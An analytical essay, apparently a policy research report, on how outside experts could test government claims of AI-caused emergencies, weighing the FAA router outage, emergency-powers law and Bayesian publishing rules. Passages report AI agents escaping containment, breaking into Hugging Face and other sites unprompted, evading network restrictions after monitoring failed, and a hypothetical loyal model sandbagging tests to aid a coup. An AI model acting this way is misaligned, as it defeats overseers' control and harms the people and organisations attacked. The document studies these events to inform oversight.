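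The FAA had rejected the AI explanation before he offered it. On Saturday the 14th, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said investigators saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". His statement deserved less weight than it seemed to at the time. As The Tribune's *Don't believe so* reports, Bedford also said the precise cause was still unknown, and his investigators had been looking for about a day. The government also had a reason to want AI cleared. Three days before the failure, the FAA had expanded SMART, an $875 million AI tool for managing air traffic, to the airspace of all 22 of its regional centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, notes the timing and the transportation secretary's statement that SMART played no part.

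What answered the claim was finding the fault. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, an Associated Press story, gives the account that Bedford presented to Congress on 1 December:

1. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. He came back on 13 November. The fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault that he didn't know about, so the router couldn't configure itself properly.
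3. He forced the installation through. The router began to flood a backup copper line with messages.
4. The flood spread and overwhelmed older routers across the network. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres, and the FAA stopped departures.

This explanation is much stronger evidence against AI involvement than a lack of evidence for it. It accounts for the whole failure, including why it began when and where it did, without a rogue AI system. Engineers had in effect already tested the explanation, since the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the systems came back once they isolated the work at the remote site.

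FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the FAA's analysis as preliminary. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, says it worked as the installer had configured it. The companies disagree about who was at fault, but neither disputes that network equipment caused the ground stop. Neither has suggested that an escaped AI system was responsible, though either company would have been better off if one had been. Ryan's (2026) *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Duffy acknowledged shortcomings in how the government had overseen its contractor.

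The other two failures have less complete explanations. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, which attributes the outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. Extra traffic exposed the defect while about 14% of the servers' capacity was already unavailable, and at the worst point more than 80% of the affected type of server had stopped responding. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Chase also blamed a software bug for its failure.

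Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. His doubt is reasonable for the narrower theory, that AI tools wrote the faulty code. To rule that out, Microsoft and Chase would have to say whether the tools had written it, and their published explanations don't seem to cover the question. The theory therefore remains possible, but this isn't evidence for it. Marcus thinks outside researchers may be able to look for evidence in public logs, as a few did after OpenAI's incidents.

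### The five cases side by side

Test results alone did not settle any of the five claims. This is partly because a capability check is most useful against a claim that goes far beyond what systems have done in tests, and only the widest reading of the outages did so.

| Claim | Test results then public | What a capability check would have said | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated US Air Force drone killed its operator (May 2023) | Simple systems had exploited bad scoring rules for years | Plausible | False. The speaker withdrew it as a thought experiment |
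| AI did 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign (November 2025) | Best 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | Plausible with human help, doubtful without it | Later tests make it easier to believe, but no outsider has confirmed the share |
| An AI system attacked Hugging Face "end to end" (July 2026) | Two models had completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network | Plausible for the break-in, untested for large-scale cooperation | True. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part without instructions |
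| Agents under test targeted real people and organisations (July 2026) | The abilities needed were well within reach | Possible, with no reliable estimate of propensity | True. AISI had the transcripts, and GitHub confirmed some of the actions |
| AI probably caused the US outages (November 2026) | Successful attacks on small simulated networks, and nothing on this scale | No help if AI-written code was to blame, untested if a rogue system was | The FAA traced the ground stop to a router installation. Microsoft and Chase blamed software bugs |

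## Refuting a false emergency: what it gains and what a wrong refutation costs

No government in the five cases used the claim to take emergency powers, but the government in the invented case asks for them. An early finding of "implausible" might help stop it from getting those powers, but a mistaken one would give any real copies of the AI more time to spread.

### Why someone might invent an AI emergency

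Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. In one scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all leading AI development under a new agency, and gets exclusive use of the best systems. He uses them for a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is blamed on a foreign power. He then invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

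That scenario requires AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. A false AI emergency doesn't require advanced AI, because a leader could blame an ordinary outage on an escaped AI system. Blaming an AI system also has advantages over blaming a foreign country, because nobody speaks for the AI system, while a foreign government can deny the charge, offer evidence or retaliate. The obvious remedies would also suit someone seeking power, because they include control of data centres, communication networks and the companies that build AI. Forethought warns that centralising AI development makes a coup easier, so a false emergency could help a leader seize power later.

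Forethought also suspects that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to get a good opportunity. If that's right, making pretexts harder to use would keep some of them from trying.

The law doesn't always require much proof of an emergency. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but doesn't define one. Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that the country has accumulated several potentially dangerous emergency powers that badly need reform. State governors also have broad powers, according to *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government. Many state emergency laws were meant for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who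 declares an emergency can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

Public fear could make such a declaration easier to accept. Cato cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely.

Politicians who don't want to seize power also use the language of emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, although only the president can do that (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, not to give the president new powers. International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email among the incidents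 that could signal the start of "catastrophic breakdowns". But the day before the speech, the head of the FAA had told Congress that a router installation caused the nationwide ground stop. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* quotes Sanders as saying, "I would rather be safe than sorry." This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it could justify almost any emergency measure if nobody asks how likely the danger is.

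### What an early finding could do

Cato wants governors to have "objective, verifiable findings" before they invoke emergency powers, and thinks an AI company's internal warning shouldn't be enough without independent scrutiny. A capability check could supply part of that scrutiny, but it would have to come early. Cato points out that Michigan and Pennsylvania limited emergency powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing indefinite emergencies, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

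A judge hearing a challenge to an emergency order has to decide quickly, often with the government's sworn statements as the main evidence, and judges tend to defer to governments on security. A published finding that no tested system comes close to the claimed act would give the challengers something specific to show the court. It probably wouldn't win the case alone, but it might persuade the judge to make the government produce its logs, in a closed hearing if necessary.

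Legislators need the finding before they vote. Congress can end a national emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents may need a two-thirds vote in both houses. It is much easier to refuse a new power, or to grant it for a week and require independent confirmation for any extension.

If the government orders an official to cut off a city's internet, that official can't investigate the AI system alone and may not know that colleagues also doubt the story. A public finding gives the official grounds to ask for a written order and the evidence behind it. Forethought considers people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power. It also notes that coups often succeed by appearing certain to succeed, so it helps if officials know that others have doubts.

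Someone has to be ready to publish a finding within a day or two. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber threats. NIST's AI centre wouldn't be independent of the government making the claim, so the first independent finding in the United States would probably come from a non-profit, a university or a foreign institute, with less access to the evidence.

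### How far a finding should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a capability check should matter. Let p be the chance that the announcement is true if a capable AI system certainly exists. Let c be the chance, judged without the announcement, that such a system exists. A true announcement requires a capable system and a false one doesn't, so:

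P(true) = p × c / (p × c + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%. If capable systems certainly existed, we would expect 100 true announcements for every 100 false ones. If there is only a 5% chance that any exist, we would expect 5 true announcements for every 100 false ones, so the chance that this one is true is 5 in 105, or about 5%.

Suppose that the 5% covers only known systems, and that if none of them can do it, there is a 20% chance that an unknown system can. Then c is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%, and the claim's probability falls only to about 19%. Even if more thorough testing lowered the figure for known systems from 5% to 1%, the claim would still have a 17% chance of being true. Lowering the chance of an unknown capable system from 20% to 5% instead would bring the claim's probability down to 9%, so it is more useful for the checker to establish upper limits on what unreleased and altered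 models could do.

The starting odds matter as well:

| Chance that the claim is true if a capable system exists (p) | c = 5% | c = 24% | c = 50% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (a bare announcement from someone with a motive to lie) | 1% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% (matching logs from several companies) | 31% | 68% | 82% | 90% |

If we already know that AI systems capable of the act exist, the check doesn't change how likely the claim is to be true. A finding of "plausible" therefore isn't evidence that AI did it. The finding can raise the estimate of someone who had assumed that AI systems were too weak, but only by removing that reason for doubt. A headline such as "Experts say AI attack on power company is plausible" would be true but would mislead many readers.

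The check also becomes less able to refute claims as systems improve. In January 2026, a checker might have put c at 5% for an unaided attack on a company's office network. By December, after AISI's results on its better protected range, c was close to 100% for a poorly defended company. With even starting odds, the probability that the same announcement was true would rise from 5% to nearly 50% in eleven months, even though the government would have offered no better evidence.

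Some claims remain much harder to match with test results, such as a week-long national blackout or copies that survive a determined effort to remove them. These claims also do the most to justify emergency powers, so a checker in December should concentrate on them. But nobody has tested how well copies survive on outside computers, so any value of c for the claim about copies is largely a guess.

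### A forger who reads the test results

Anyone who wants to fake an AI emergency can read the same evaluations as the checker. A careful forger would describe a break-in at a poorly defended company, name a recent model and leave out anything no tested system has done, and the checker would have to call the story plausible.

The objection is correct, but a forger who stays within the test results is limited in what they can claim. If a company loses its email, for example, technicians can handle it without emergency legislation. To justify broad powers, the forger has to describe something larger or more persistent, which is harder to match with published tests.

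The forger also has to fake the evidence, beginning with the power company's logs. Internet providers and hosting companies should have traces of the traffic between the machines. Running the model leaves records of processor use, and perhaps bills, with whoever owns the computers. The developer should have records of the model's work and of its weights being copied out of its systems. A language model could easily invent thousands of log entries and messages like those from the Hugging Face attack, but making them agree with records that other organisations hold is much harder.

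Suppose the forger has a 30% chance of deceiving or recruiting each of four record holders. If the chances are independent, the forger succeeds with all four only 0.8% of the time. But a government can pressure all four at once, so the chances may not be independent. It would probably find it easier to keep them quiet than to make them all lie, so a checker should expect a forger to withhold records.

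Suppose a government's claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a government making a false claim would withhold its records 90% of the time. If an honest government would withhold them only 10% of the time, a refusal to release them lowers the chance that the claim is true to 10%. But an honest government might withhold them half the time, for example to protect its monitoring methods, and then a refusal lowers the chance only to 36%. Letting a few trusted outsiders see the records in private would make protecting those methods a much weaker excuse for refusing.

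Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists heavy classification and the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among the traits of cyber conflict. He also notes that state and local governments, rather than the national one, manage much of America's critical infrastructure. That would help refute a false emergency, because a president who invented an attack wouldn't directly control all the records.

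A story can be true even if nobody raised an alarm. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into knew about the break-ins until Anthropic reviewed its records. A checker should therefore request the raw logs as well as ask whether anyone noticed an attack.

A staged attack is much harder to expose than an invented one. In Forethought's scenario, an AI system really attacks, so the damage and logs are genuine, and the lie is about who ordered it. If the leader blamed an escaped AI system instead of a foreign power, a capability check would support the story. To disprove it, investigators would have to find the instructions the system received, the account it used and whoever paid for the computing. Forethought also says the leaders of an AI project could hide how capable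 their systems are, even by telling a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests. A checker who relied on those tests might wrongly conclude that no AI system was involved.

### Who gains from a frightening story

The initial odds that a claim is true depend partly on who is making it and what they would gain. Critics accuse both AI companies and governments of exaggerating. In September 2026, a New York Post investigation quoted technology insiders who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold "rogue AI" hacks to win regulation that would shut out competitors. Hussain (2026) explains in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* that if the leading companies get to define safety, compliance costs could rise fastest for their rivals, open-source projects and foreign firms.

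Hussain also suspects a publicity campaign because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their disclosures within two weeks in July. But the first report came from the victim, and Michigan Public gives a simpler explanation for the last one: OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records.

The insiders don't deny the break-in. RedState's *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026), a conservative opinion piece that repeats parts of the Post's story, quotes Akhil Verghese, founder of an AI software company. He says the models "did exactly what they were told to do" and lacked adequate containment. Abhi Kumar, co-founder of Voice AI, also blames a badly built test environment. Two experts make similar points in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Vishal Misra of Columbia University calls the security "extremely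 lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, sees negligence rather than an extremely capable AI going rogue.

The critics may well be right about the negligence, but Verghese's description omits that OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking tasks, not to attack Hugging Face. The critics' argument is mostly about who was to blame and how worried people should be. A checker can accept much of it and still conclude that AI agents carried out the attack without being told to.

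The companies do have financial interests. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that both companies announced preliminary filings for share listings in early June while warning about their technology. It also reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". The consumer group Public Citizen complains instead that large technology companies fought meaningful regulation and then asked for help once the dangers appeared. Both criticisms could be true, since a company can oppose rules that would restrict it while wanting rules that would hurt its rivals.

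Outside investigators have repeatedly found more than the companies first reported. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which calls the word "rogue" misleading, reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation that found about 1,200 agents communicating. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Cotra's view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a personal judgement that is much harder to verify than the number of agents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to leave each other messages. ITPro describes this as closer to spam than hacking. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* reports that Transluce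 found signs that OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had meddled with the site but said there was no breach.

OpenAI also took 84 days to tell Services Australia that its agents had breached a health statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. A company trying to use its incidents for publicity would be unlikely to wait that long or leave outsiders to find so many of them. The evidence on individual incidents suggests under-reporting more than exaggeration. It doesn't settle whether the companies exaggerate future dangers, because a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing incident and still issue dramatic forecasts.

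The checker should also look at what headline numbers count. The "tens of thousands" of incidents that Tom's Hardware reports, citing Axios, include failed attempts, and some come from tests in which companies deliberately pushed models to misbehave. In the invented case, the developer might want to deny an escape as much as the government wants to announce one, so the checker should ask both for records.

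### Aluminium tubes and the Sony hack

Technical experts have challenged official security claims before, with very different results. In 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which had long experience with centrifuges, found that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for an efficient centrifuge, but that they matched the dimensions of an 81-millimetre rocket Iraq already made.

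The specialists were right, but their doubts didn't change the decision. In the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002, most agencies sided with the CIA, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A summary for the public said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, without mentioning that these included the Energy Department's centrifuge experts. Congress authorised the use of force that month. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that the evidence pointed to rockets.

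The Energy Department had also agreed with the majority, based on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. A check can likewise refute one part of a government's story and leave the government with other arguments for what it wants to do.

The doubters did worse in the Sony Pictures case. Hackers attacked the company in November 2014, destroying data and publishing stolen emails, and the FBI blamed North Korea in December. Several security researchers were unconvinced, and some questioned whether North Korea was capable of the attack. Hector Monsegur, a former hacker who had become an FBI informant, told CBS News that moving so much data would have overwhelmed the country's small internet connection.

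That was a kind of capability check, but it wrongly assumed that the hackers had to send the stolen data home. Hackers can store data on rented or hijacked computers elsewhere. In 2018, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they said worked for the North Korean government. They connected him to the attack through email accounts, network addresses and code that also appeared in other attacks. No court has tried him, and North Korea denies involvement, so the charges contradict the doubters but don't formally prove them wrong. The New York Times had reported in January 2015 that American intelligence got into North Korean networks before the attack, so the government may have had good evidence that it didn't want to show.

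The Energy Department's experts were in a better position than the Sony doubters because they knew the tubes' exact measurements and what centrifuges require, while the Sony doubters had to guess at the limits of a secretive state. A capability check is like the tubes case when the government names a model that outsiders have tested, and like the Sony case when it blames an unidentified system. The tubes case also shows why technical doubts should be public before the vote, with the experts' names and reasons.

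### What a wrong denial costs

A wrong denial could delay a shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff spotted one escape before the Hugging Face attack and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing. OpenAI shut the models down only after they hacked another AI company. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model getting round its network restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours.

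Those delays happened inside a company that owned the machines and had no public argument about whether the event was real. An outside body that called a real escape implausible could delay the response by days. If the number of copies doubled every day, a three-day delay would leave eight times as many to remove. If it doubled every six hours, the delay would leave about 4,000 times as many. Nobody has measured how fast escaped copies would spread, and they might well die out, but the harm from delay could be very large.

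A wrong denial would also damage trust. If a testing institute had dismissed the Hugging Face report on 16 July, OpenAI's admission five days later would have made the institute's next finding much easier to ignore. A government that later invented an emergency could cite the mistake when the institute disputed its claim.

### When publishing is worth the risk

Let q be the chance that the claim is true after the check. B is the expected benefit of publishing if the claim is false, and C is the expected cost if it is true, including lost trust. The expected gain from publishing "implausible" is:

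(1 − q) × B − q × C

This is positive when q/(1 − q) is less than B/C. With even starting odds, q/(1 − q) equals c, the chance that a capable system exists. The rule then becomes very simple, which is to publish if:

c < B/C

If c is 5%, publishing a denial is worthwhile unless a wrong one would do at least 20 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. If c is 24%, the limit falls to about four times. If capable systems certainly exist, publishing is worthwhile only if a correct denial would do more good than a wrong one would do harm, and the checker would have no technical reason to deny the claim.

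B and C depend on whether the government acts on the finding. A government that has invented an emergency may ignore it, whereas an honest government may take it seriously and hesitate. Suppose a false emergency and a real escape would do equal harm. If the finding has a 10% chance of stopping the false emergency and a 50% chance of delaying the response to a real escape long enough for the full harm to occur, B/C is 0.2. Publishing is then justified if c is 5%, but not if it is 24%.

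The checker can reduce the harm from a mistake by separating the request for emergency powers from the immediate safety measures. In the same statement, the checker can question the emergency, tell owners to disconnect suspect machines and preserve the evidence, and ask the developer to pause the model. Most of these safety measures need no new powers and do limited harm if the claim is false. If they reduced the chance of a harmful delay from 50% to 10%, B/C would rise to 1, and publishing would also be justified at 24%.

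These numbers are invented, and a real checker couldn't estimate B or C closely. The rule is still useful because it shows that even a small chance of being wrong can be too high, and that a checker may have reason to stay silent even when the check is good.

### Choosing the words

A checker who has decided to publish could use any of three wordings, and they need different amounts of evidence:

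| Wording | What it asserts | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No tested system has shown this" | A fact about published tests | A thorough, recent search for results | Readers may take it as a denial that the event happened |
| "Implausible" | A judgement that the event probably didn't happen as described | An essential requirement far beyond tested systems, and an estimate for unknown ones | A new or badly tested system may have done it |
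| "Ruled out" | The event can't have happened as described | Records that contradict the claim | A single overlooked fact makes it wrong |

"No tested system has shown this" is the safest statement because it can remain true even if the event turns out to be real. That also makes it weak, since the government can reply that the escaped system is new. That reply is less convincing if the statement also includes evidence of a very large gap between the claimed act and the best test result.

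"Implausible" is more useful to a judge or legislator, but people may disagree about what it means. In the early 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now use a scale on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The 5% and 19% results from the earlier example both fit that phrase, though publishing might be justified for only one of them. So it's better to give a rough number and say how much of it comes from the possibility of an unknown system.

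Capability tests alone can never justify "ruled out", because a failed test doesn't set a firm upper limit on what AI systems can do. Other records sometimes justify it, for example by showing that the power company's network never went down, or that the computers that supposedly held the copies were switched off all week. That part of the story is then false no matter how capable AI systems are.

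A checker assessing the invented announcement in December 2026 couldn't honestly call the whole story implausible. A fair statement would be: "An AI system could have broken into the company's office network if the network was poorly defended. No published test shows copies surviving on outside computers while the owners try to remove them, and the government has released no logs. Owners of suspect machines should disconnect them now and preserve the evidence. This assessment expires on 31 January 2027, or sooner if investigators recover a running copy."
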